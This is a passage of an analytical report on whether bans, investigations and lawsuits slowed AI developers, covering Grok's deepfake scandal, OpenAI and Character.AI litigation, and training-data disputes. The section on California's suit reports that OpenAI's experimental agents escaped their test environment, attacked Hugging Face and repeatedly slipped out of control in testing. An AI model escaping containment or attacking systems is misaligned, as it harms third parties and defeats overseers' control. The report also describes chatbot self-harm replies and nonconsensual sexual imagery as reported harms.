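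All three countries lifted their blocks in exchange for changes or promises. The Philippines restored access on 21 January after xAI promised to remove the image-editing tools that had caused concern. Malaysia did so on 23 January, once its regulator was satisfied that X had added safeguards, and said it would keep watching. Indonesia conditionally lifted its block on 1 February, after 22 days, when X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken. The ministry reserved the right to block Grok again.

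X itself stayed online in all three countries, so the company kept most of its advertising there. SpaceX's AI segment, which contains xAI and X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its public share sale. If the three countries brought in 5 percent of this, and all of that revenue stopped for 22 days, the loss would be about $10 million. The segment spent $7.7 billion on data centres and other capital goods that quarter, or $10 million roughly every three hours.

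American lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. Removal could have hurt xAI more than national bans, because it would have cut off new downloads on most phones outside China, but both apps stayed in the stores.

The promises did not solve the problem. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that NBC News found it doing so in public in April. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a WIRED investigation, reports that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own website in June. None of the three countries reimposed its block during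 those months. So xAI regained access without finishing the safety work, and the blocks forced it to spend less time on that work than a more careful company would have spent.

### Investigations that have not reached a decision

Regulators in Britain and the European Union have larger penalties available, but they have been much slower.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires a platform to reassess its risks before it makes a significant change to its service. If Ofcom finds that X broke this duty when it added Grok's image editing, that would be close to an official finding that X took a safety shortcut.

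Ofcom's investigation covers only X. On 3 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Two weeks later, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok on X from their own accounts.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case against X to the duties on illegal content, which cover intimate images made without consent and sexual images of children. It had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, and X fixed this when told. Ofcom then stopped pursuing the duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official page on the case, says that the regulator is still gathering evidence on the remaining duties. If the evidence is strong enough, Ofcom will send X a provisional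 notice and consider its reply before reaching a final decision. Almost eleven months after opening the case, it had not issued that notice. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) makes a decision sound nearer than it is by describing a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok's features, as the Act requires for changes this important. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports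 assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case.

An earlier case against X suggests how long the Commission may take. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, after a two-year investigation. The fine was mainly for the blue checkmarks that X sells to users, which the Commission considered deceptive, and did not concern Grok. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X has asked a European court to annul the fine, and that the US Justice Department backed the challenge in September 2026, as it had backed xAI in a lawsuit over gas turbines at a data centre. Another two-year investigation would last until January 2028. Grok's first four major versions came out about seven months apart, so at that pace xAI could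 release three more before the Commission decided.

The French criminal inquiry began before the image scandal. Prosecutors first examined X's algorithms and its handling of data, and later added suspected complicity in spreading child pornography and Grok's sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May they announced that investigating judges would take over, and asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August the prosecutor Johanna Brousse was still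 calling for this step against Musk in a book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

On 16 January, two days after opening an investigation, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop making and distributing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. The letter was a warning, and California would have needed a court to enforce it. In April the investigation was still open, as were others in Canada, Britain and Brazil.

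Private suits began at about the same time. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of herself. Later plaintiffs have accused the company of leaving out standard guardrails and of training its model on child abuse images. Oregon and Virginia sued the company on 23 November 2026. Oregon is seeking civil penalties for each violation, the return of any wrongful profits and a permanent injunction that could force changes to the product. Its complaint gives the total only as more than $1 million. Neither state's suit has gone to trial.

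### What the regulators could take

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements.

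The size of the maximum fine depends on whose revenue the regulator counts. The AI segment's revenue for 2025 was $3.2 billion, of which 6 percent is $192 million and 10 percent is $320 million. If the Commission counted all of SpaceX, whose revenue reached $7.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, the European maximum would be nearly $1.9 billion at that rate, which is less than a month of the AI segment's capital spending. A fine near the maximum would be a serious loss for most companies, but SpaceX could probably pay it without postponing a data centre, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

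SpaceX had reserved $530 million for lawsuits as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to WIRED's article *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. By August 2026 its reserve for losses it considered probable was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The litigation also includes privacy and patent disputes, as Swift (2026) reports in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, so Clubic oversimplifies when it attributes the earlier reserve to Grok alone. SpaceX has not said how much of the money is for Grok. If all $354 million were, it would equal about four days of the AI segment's capital spending.

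### xAI's funding, users and models

Investors kept funding xAI during the scandal. On 6 January 2026, while Grok was still producing the images, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February, the day before the search in Paris. In June, SpaceX set out to raise $75 billion in a public share sale that valued the company at almost $1.77 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Seeks $75 Billion in Record IPO to Fund AI, Launch* (2026). Most of that value rests on rockets, satellites and hopes for the future, so the share sale is weak evidence of what investors thought of Grok, but it does show that the scandal had not cut off the company's access to money. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to markets because of the inquiries.

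It is harder to tell whether Grok lost users. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of March 2026. An outside estimate for the end of 2025 was 83.5 million, but the two figures come from different methods, so they do not prove growth. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment was about 2 percent higher in the first quarter than its quarterly average for 2025. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that it then jumped to $2.6 billion in the second quarter. By then, much of the AI business was selling computing power to others, so the jump is not evidence that more people were paying for Grok.

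The company sped up its computing build-out. Its AI capital spending was more than twice the 2025 quarterly average in the first quarter of 2026, when all three blocks were in force and most of the investigations began. It released a test version of Grok 4.20, the next update to the model, in February.

Grok 5, the next major version, was delayed twice. Musk first promised it for the end of 2025. In November 2025, weeks before the image editing spread, he moved it to the first quarter of 2026, so the scandal cannot explain that delay. Grok 5 missed the new date too, and SpaceX's filing in late spring still counted only four major versions. The scandal could have contributed to the second delay, for example by taking up engineers' time or Musk's own, but nothing in SpaceX's account of its models in the filing suggests so. SpaceX lists chips, data centres and electricity as the main limits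 on AI's growth. But a company that is selling shares has little reason to blame its own conduct, so the omission is weak evidence that the scandal played no part.

The table covers the restrictions on DeepSeek and the three blocks of Grok.

| Restriction | Ground | Length | Condition for lifting | Visible effect on model releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Inadequate answers about personal data | From 30 January 2025; still in force at the end of that year | None announced | None; five releases between March and December 2025 |
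| DeepSeek, South Korea (new downloads only) | Data sent abroad without consent | 72 days | Corrected data transfers and a new privacy policy | None; an improved V3 came out during the pause |
| DeepSeek, Germany (request to app stores) | Unlawful transfer of data to China | No fixed length; Apple and Google had to decide | Proof that the data was safe in China, or an end to the transfers | None |
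| DeepSeek, government devices in Taiwan, Australia, the Czech Republic and US states | National security and Chinese state access to data | Open-ended | None announced | None |
| Grok, Indonesia | Sexual deepfakes made without consent | 22 days | A letter from X listing its safeguards | None; a test version of Grok 4.20 followed in February |
| Grok, Malaysia | Sexualised images and inadequate safeguards | 12 days | Added safeguards on X | None |
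| Grok, the Philippines | Safety of children | 5 days | A promise to remove the image-editing tools | None |

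## What have lawsuits over chatbot harms cost OpenAI and Character.AI?

Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, and OpenAI have faced more lawsuits over chatbot harms than most developers. Bereaved families sued first, and state governments followed. Lawsuits can last years, whereas the longest block of Grok lasted 22 days, and a developer that loses may have to pay damages and change its product. By October 2026, Character.AI was bankrupt and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

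### Did OpenAI rush GPT-4o?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam told the chatbot about several suicide attempts, and that it sometimes pointed him to crisis lines but also gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

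The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before Google presented a new model. They say Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google's presentation would be on 14 May, and moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May from later that year. He allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

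The claim about the single week rests on press reports, chiefly a July 2024 Washington Post article about OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks such as help with building weapons. A team member told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the schedule had been tight and this was not the best way to work. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

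Other testing took longer. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-4o, the safety report it published that August, that outside red teamers had worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. They tested for about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. This timeline is consistent with a hurried release, but not with the claim that all of the safety testing took place in one week.

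If OpenAI had waited for the outside testers to finish, GPT-4o would have come out about six weeks later. If it skipped months of work, it might have gained two or three months. If the preparedness team's week was sufficient and the later red teaming was only a further check, the launch saved no necessary testing time. Any time gained was in releasing a product, since OpenAI had largely finished training GPT-4o by then. An earlier launch would have brought its next model forward only indirectly, through extra revenue or user feedback.

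It is also doubtful that the missing weeks of testing would have saved Adam. The preparedness team was not studying how the model treated a suicidal teenager. The Raines infer from the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, that the company's other tests of GPT-4o used single questions, and that the model handled every request for self-harm instructions in them correctly. When OpenAI later tested GPT-4o in longer conversations, the success rate fell to 73.5 percent. More weeks of single-question tests would probably not have exposed this weakness. Tests with long conversations might have, if OpenAI had thought to run them.

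Some of the decisions the Raines complain about did not save OpenAI time. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with rules that the model should let distressed users feel heard and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to the subjects that call for extra care. The Raines believe OpenAI did this to keep people talking. The company may instead have thought that a flat refusal would abandon someone in a crisis. In either case, both changes were decisions about how the product should behave, and the second came nine months after the launch.

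On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A spokesperson expressed sympathy and said the company was reviewing the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has not accepted that haste made its safeguards less reliable in long conversations.

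The suit came more than 15 months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o and 19 days after it released GPT-5. Any benefit the company got from launching GPT-4o early came long before the suit.

### From one family to a dozen governments

Other families soon made the same allegation about the single week of testing. It appears in complaints from November 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, and in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which a Canadian mother filed in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide. By then, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, The Next Web (2026) reported. They included claims by seven families over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province's government brought its own suit in September.

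The private claims have also become more varied. In October 2026, families and users sued over the death of a 15-year-old and over damage to their mental health (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A proposed class action concerns the collection of children's data. California's courts have combined many of the injury cases into one coordinated proceeding, so OpenAI should not have to argue every point again before a different judge.

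The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The orders did not require any company to change or withdraw a product.

Florida was the first state to sue, in June 2026. Later that month, several states jointly subpoenaed documents from OpenAI, days after the company filed to go public (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Eight states sued on 14 October, and California and Oregon followed in November.

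| State and date | Main allegations | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI put speed to market before users' safety, ignored experts' warnings and collected children's data without real parental oversight | Damages and a court order |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, 14 October 2026 | OpenAI promised safety without good grounds, harmed children and took their data without proper consent | Remedies under each state's consumer protection law, and in some cases its privacy law |
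| California, 16 November 2026 | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring | An end to the practice, a court order and civil penalties |
| Oregon, 17 November 2026 | OpenAI made children emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and misled their parents | $2.035 billion, stronger safeguards and an end to misleading claims |

All of these suits are at an early stage. The eight states that sued on 14 October coordinated their complaints and share the same lawyers, but each filed in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that, with Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. A loss in any one of them could force OpenAI to change its product, even if it won the other eight.

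The eight states accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with too little testing, but their main charge is deception, which has less to do with speed. A developer could face the same charge for exaggerating the results of a year of testing, and might avoid it by admitting that it rushed. Correcting a marketing claim also takes much less time than making a model safer, so a state could win on deception without delaying OpenAI at all.

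California's suit concerns an attack by AI agents, not harm to teenagers. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were already escaping.

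*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blamed a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

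The order California is seeking could directly delay frontier development. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely, or to rebuild its test environment before using it again, research could stop until the company complied. The other suits mostly seek money and changes to ChatGPT, which OpenAI can provide while it trains its next model.

### What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT

The Raines asked for compulsory age checks, parental consent and controls for younger users, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI went part of the way within months:

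- It introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued.
- It began sending conversations that showed acute distress to slower models, which reason before they answer.
- It updated ChatGPT's main model in October 2025, with advice from more than 170 doctors and mental health specialists.
- It began estimating users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026, so that it could apply its safeguards for teenagers to people who had not given their real age.
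- It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The lawsuits were only one reason for these changes. Journalists were reporting on users' delusions at the same time, and OpenAI had begun some of the work before the Raines sued. It had also tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but brought it back within days because paying users missed it. OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-4o, which the Raines blamed for their son's death, for almost six months after they sued.

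If 100 employees had spent six months on these changes, the total would have been 50 person-years. That is a small share of the work done at a company with several thousand staff, though people who also work on new models did some of it. The October update, for example, required the kind of training that OpenAI gives every model before release.

OpenAI kept releasing new models after the Raine suit, including GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, within four months of the filing. It launched a new system of autonomous agents at the start of October 2026, while dozens of suits were pending.

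OpenAI did delay one feature, erotica for adults in ChatGPT. Altman had announced it for December 2025, but the company moved it to 2026, saying that it first wanted to get better at telling adults from children. This delay is easy to connect with the lawsuits, but it affected a feature rather than a model.

OpenAI seems to have reassigned staff more in response to competition than to litigation. In early December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed work on advertising and shopping so that employees could improve ChatGPT. No similar reassignment after the Raine suit has been made public.

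The lawsuits could still have caused delays that were not made public. A company seldom announces that a model would have come out earlier if its researchers had not been helping lawyers find documents. Altman is a defendant in both the Raine and the Florida cases, and preparing to testify would take some of his time. These effects probably add up to days or weeks over several years, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure them.

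### How large could the state suits become?

The case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best guide to how large these suits could become. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also promised stronger protection for children. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the deal may have encouraged states to pursue other technology companies, and note that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta.

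Some outlets gave the figure as $942 million rather than $18 billion. The smaller number may count only part of the deal, such as one payment or one group of claimants, but this is a guess. The $18 billion is the better figure to compare with the suits against OpenAI because Levy, writing for the Associated Press, describes it as the settlement that covered nearly all the states.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the settlement cost it roughly 33 days of revenue. A bill of the same size, $18 billion, would exceed OpenAI's entire revenue for that year, which was about $13 billion. The Italian fine was less than six days of OpenAI's revenue.

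Early in 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion in spending on computing power by 2030, or some $120 billion a year. At that rate, an $18 billion bill would equal very roughly eight weeks of computing spending. If OpenAI had to pay it all at once and could not raise or borrow money to replace it, the company might fall that far behind its plans, a far larger effect than any of the service blocks had. But investors put $110 billion into OpenAI in a single round in February 2026, so it could probably replace the money, at some cost to its existing shareholders.

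OpenAI may also owe much less than Meta did. The states accused Meta of harming children over many years, on platforms where teenagers spend hours a day. OpenAI told Levy that teenage users average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. But several claims against OpenAI concern deaths, and the complaints quote what the chatbot wrote to the person who died. A jury may find those messages easier to judge than the effect of a social media feed.

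Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion from OpenAI, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). That is roughly $475 for each of the state's approximately 4.3 million residents, compared with about $53 per American in the Meta settlement. If every state asked for as much per resident, the total would be around $160 billion, which even OpenAI would struggle to pay.

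That total is not a forecast, because plaintiffs usually ask for more than they expect to get. Oregon's 56-page complaint does not explain how the state reached its figure, according to 中新经纬's *上市前夕，OpenAI被索赔133亿元* (2026), a Chinese report on the case. Dan Rayfield, the state's attorney general, said his office based it on the number of under-age users in Oregon and the penalties the law allows. Even if OpenAI paid Oregon in full, the amount would equal about six days of its planned spending on computing.

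The Meta case also shows how slowly such backlash arrives. A group of states announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021. Most of them sued in October 2023 and settled almost three years later. If the October 2026 suits against OpenAI take as long, they will end in the summer of 2029. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart, so OpenAI could release another generation of models before it paid anything.

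The lawsuits could cost OpenAI money long before any verdict by lowering the price of its planned share sale. OpenAI filed confidentially for the sale in June 2026 and could go ahead in 2027. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on such sales, told CNBC that investors often ask outside law firms to estimate how a case might end, then factor that into the price they will pay. If OpenAI sold $50 billion of shares and investors took 2 percent off the price because of the suits, it would raise $1 billion less, about what it plans to spend on computing in three days.

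### Character.AI and the Garcia suit

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, partly over safety concerns. They left in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT and six months before Google offered its own chatbot. Shazeer later said that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. Some of Character.AI's lead over Google therefore probably came from releasing a product that a more cautious company had held back.

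Character.AI also postponed work on protecting children. Teenagers could use it from the start, but it introduced a separate model for them only in December 2024, after Megan Garcia had sued the company, its founders and Google in October. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III of Florida, had died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to one of the company's characters.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI's broadest defence was that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, but the judge was not yet prepared to accept this argument. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in three other states, but they did not publish the terms.

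Kentucky sued the company in the same month as the settlement. The state asked for a permanent court order, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The state also named the two founders as defendants (Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint*).

Character.AI had meanwhile given up part of its business. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it removed their access over the following months. This went much further than OpenAI's changes, since open-ended conversation was Character.AI's main product. The company said at the time that minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

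### Why did Character.AI run out of money?

Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer, on 12 October 2026. A court filing from the next day puts high costs first and mentions possible liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators as additional burdens, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), though, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) repeated this explanation, which gives the impression that lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

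The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, gave figures in a sworn declaration. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, summarises them:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Subscription revenue, August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising revenue, August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Total revenue, August 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss per month | About $8–9 million |
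| Computing as a share of costs | 45 percent |

Character.AI's monthly revenue of $5.3 million and loss of $8–9 million imply costs of $13.3–14.3 million a month. If computing made up 45 percent of that, it cost $6.0–6.4 million, more than the company's entire revenue. Character.AI would therefore have lost around $1 million a month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers, staff or anything else except computing.

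Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court its legal costs had been enormous and had contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. According to Koebler, Character.AI had also tried to save money by making its product worse, but this did not work.

The restrictions on minors do not seem to have made revenue collapse either. Advertising brought in $0.5 million in July 2025, before the company announced the restrictions, and five times as much in August 2026. Subscription revenue had also grown since January 2024, when it was $0.6 million a month. The restrictions may still have slowed this growth. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users by the time of Adams's declaration, compared with the 20 million it had claimed in 2025. It is unclear how many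 left because of the restrictions and how many because the product got worse.

The lawsuits probably did most of their damage by driving away investors. A company that loses $8–9 million a month needs around $100 million a year from outside, and Rijo reports that the suits and the regulators' attention scared off potential investors. Without that legal pressure, Character.AI might have raised enough to continue for another year or two, and computing might have become cheap enough in that time for the company to break even. So the legal trouble may well have determined when Character.AI failed, even though it was not the main source of the losses.

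Disney opened the bankruptcy bidding with an offer of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, but not for the app. Character.AI warned that it would shut the service down if nobody offered to run it. In early December 2026, it announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The service will continue, but the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, about 30 times the winning bid.

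### Similar claims against a small company and a large one

Families accused both companies of building chatbots that drew teenagers into emotional dependence and failed them in a crisis. Such a case costs roughly the same to defend whatever the company's size. If the defense cost $10 million, that would equal about eight weeks of Character.AI's revenue at its August 2026 level, but less than seven hours of OpenAI's at its 2025 level. Relative to revenue, a $10 million bill would be about as large for Character.AI as Oregon's entire $2 billion demand would be for OpenAI.

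The claims also affected Character.AI's core business more than OpenAI's. People came to Character.AI for long, emotional conversations with characters, so any rule that made those conversations shorter or less engaging made the product worse. According to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it to learn, find information or get things done. OpenAI can add parental controls and change how the model handles distress without losing much of this use, and its business customers will hardly notice.

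OpenAI also spends more than it earns, so it needs investors to survive. But investors think it may become one of the most valuable companies in the world, and a few billion dollars in damages would not change that judgement much. Character.AI offered no comparable prospect. It had largely stopped building its own large models in 2024 and relied more on other companies' models.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is limited evidence of whether lawsuits delay frontier development, because the company was no longer trying to build a leading model by then. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and a number of their researchers. Much of the money went to Character.AI's shareholders. The company went bankrupt two years later.

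Shazeer and De Freitas, who had made the early decisions, fared much better than Character.AI. Google made Shazeer a technical co-lead of Gemini, its main family of AI models. Both men still had to answer Garcia's lawsuit and then Kentucky's, but the litigation did not keep Shazeer from working on frontier AI.

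## Has backlash reached training, data or computing power?

OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Character.AI mostly faced action against products they had already released. To delay the next model, a regulator or court has to take away an input such as data or computing power, or keep the finished model off the market. Several attempts since 2024 came closer to this than the service blocks did, but none has clearly delayed a company in developing a frontier model.

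### Meta's eleven months without European posts

In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. Anyone who objected could fill in a form. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed people's consent. On 14 June Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, asked the company to pause, and it did.

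Europe's privacy regulators took until December to agree on guidance about AI training. They accepted that a developer could rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis OpenAI had chosen in Italy, if it met certain conditions. Meta then rewrote its notices, simplified the objection form and, after an 11-month delay, began using the posts on 27 May 2025. Four days earlier, a Cologne court had refused a German consumer group's request to stop it.

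Meta kept releasing models during the pause. It published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, two more versions that year, and Llama 4 in April 2025, seven weeks before it could use the European posts. It had trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from other sources, and it could still use public posts from other countries. Meta complained that without the European data its products would understand local languages and culture less well. That may be true, but it would make the products worse for Europeans without delaying new models.

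It is also doubtful that Meta took a safety shortcut. The company said it had told European regulators about its plans in March 2024 and taken their comments into account. It seems to have misjudged what they would accept.

X is a better example of a shortcut. In May 2024 it began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and only later gave them a way to opt out. The Irish regulator took X to court that August. Within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and it made the commitment permanent in September. But xAI released Grok-2 five days after the first agreement, so losing three months of European posts is very unlikely to have delayed that model.

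### Anthropic's pirated books

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections such as Library Genesis. It could have bought the books, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog", according to a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup in a suit brought by authors. In 2024 Anthropic started buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

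If the scanning took about a year, Anthropic got its library up to a year sooner by pirating books than it would have by buying them. The effect on its first models was probably smaller, because the company could have trained on other text while it waited.

Judge Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic therefore faced a trial over the downloads. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per deliberately infringed work, and the final list contained about 482,000 works, so the theoretical maximum was around $72 billion.

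Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. It agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate collections once it no longer had any legal duty to preserve them as evidence. It did not have to withdraw or retrain a model. The authors had little prospect of forcing it to do so, since the judge had already found the training itself lawful.

The settlement equalled about three and a half months of Anthropic's revenue at the August 2025 rate of just over $5 billion a year. But three days before the settlement became public, the company had announced $13 billion of new investment, nearly nine times as much, and it could pay the settlement in four instalments over two years. By February 2026 its revenue had reached a rate of $14 billion a year, and the settlement equalled less than six weeks of it.

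Anthropic therefore got the books up to a year early and paid for them about four years later, when it was far richer. The payment probably did not reduce its spending on computing power by much, given how much new investment it had raised. In this case the developer seems to have gained time, and perhaps money too.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator could do more damage by ordering a developer to delete a model built on wrongly obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this to several companies, usually through a settlement. The agency accuses a company of deceiving people or breaking a privacy law. The company then signs an order to delete specified data and any models or algorithms it developed even partly from that data. It has a deadline, often 90 days, and must confirm in writing that it has complied. Each violation of the order can bring a fine.

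| Company and year | Data at issue | What it had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles it had collected by deception | Algorithms it derived from the profiles |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos that users had stored in its app | Face recognition models |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Information from children under 13, collected without parents' consent | Algorithms it built with the children's data |
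| Ring, 2023 | Customers' home videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully | Models and other products it derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images of shoppers' faces | Face recognition models and algorithms |

None of these companies was developing frontier models. For a frontier developer, the effect would depend on when the order came. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. On 16,000 chips, repeating that work would take about 80 days, plus the time to clean the data and redo the later stages of training. An order during or soon after training could therefore delay a developer by about three months.

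Most orders would come later than that. Everalbum introduced face recognition in 2017, four years before it had to delete its models. A frontier developer would probably have replaced the model by the time it received such an order, so the order would matter mainly if it also covered newer models. It could, since developers often use one model to write training data for the next, and the phrase "in whole or in part" might cover a model trained on that data.

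The FTC is unlikely to test this soon. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because it considered the order a burden on innovation. Private plaintiffs may be more determined. *The New York Times* asked a court in 2023 to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles.

### xAI's gas turbines

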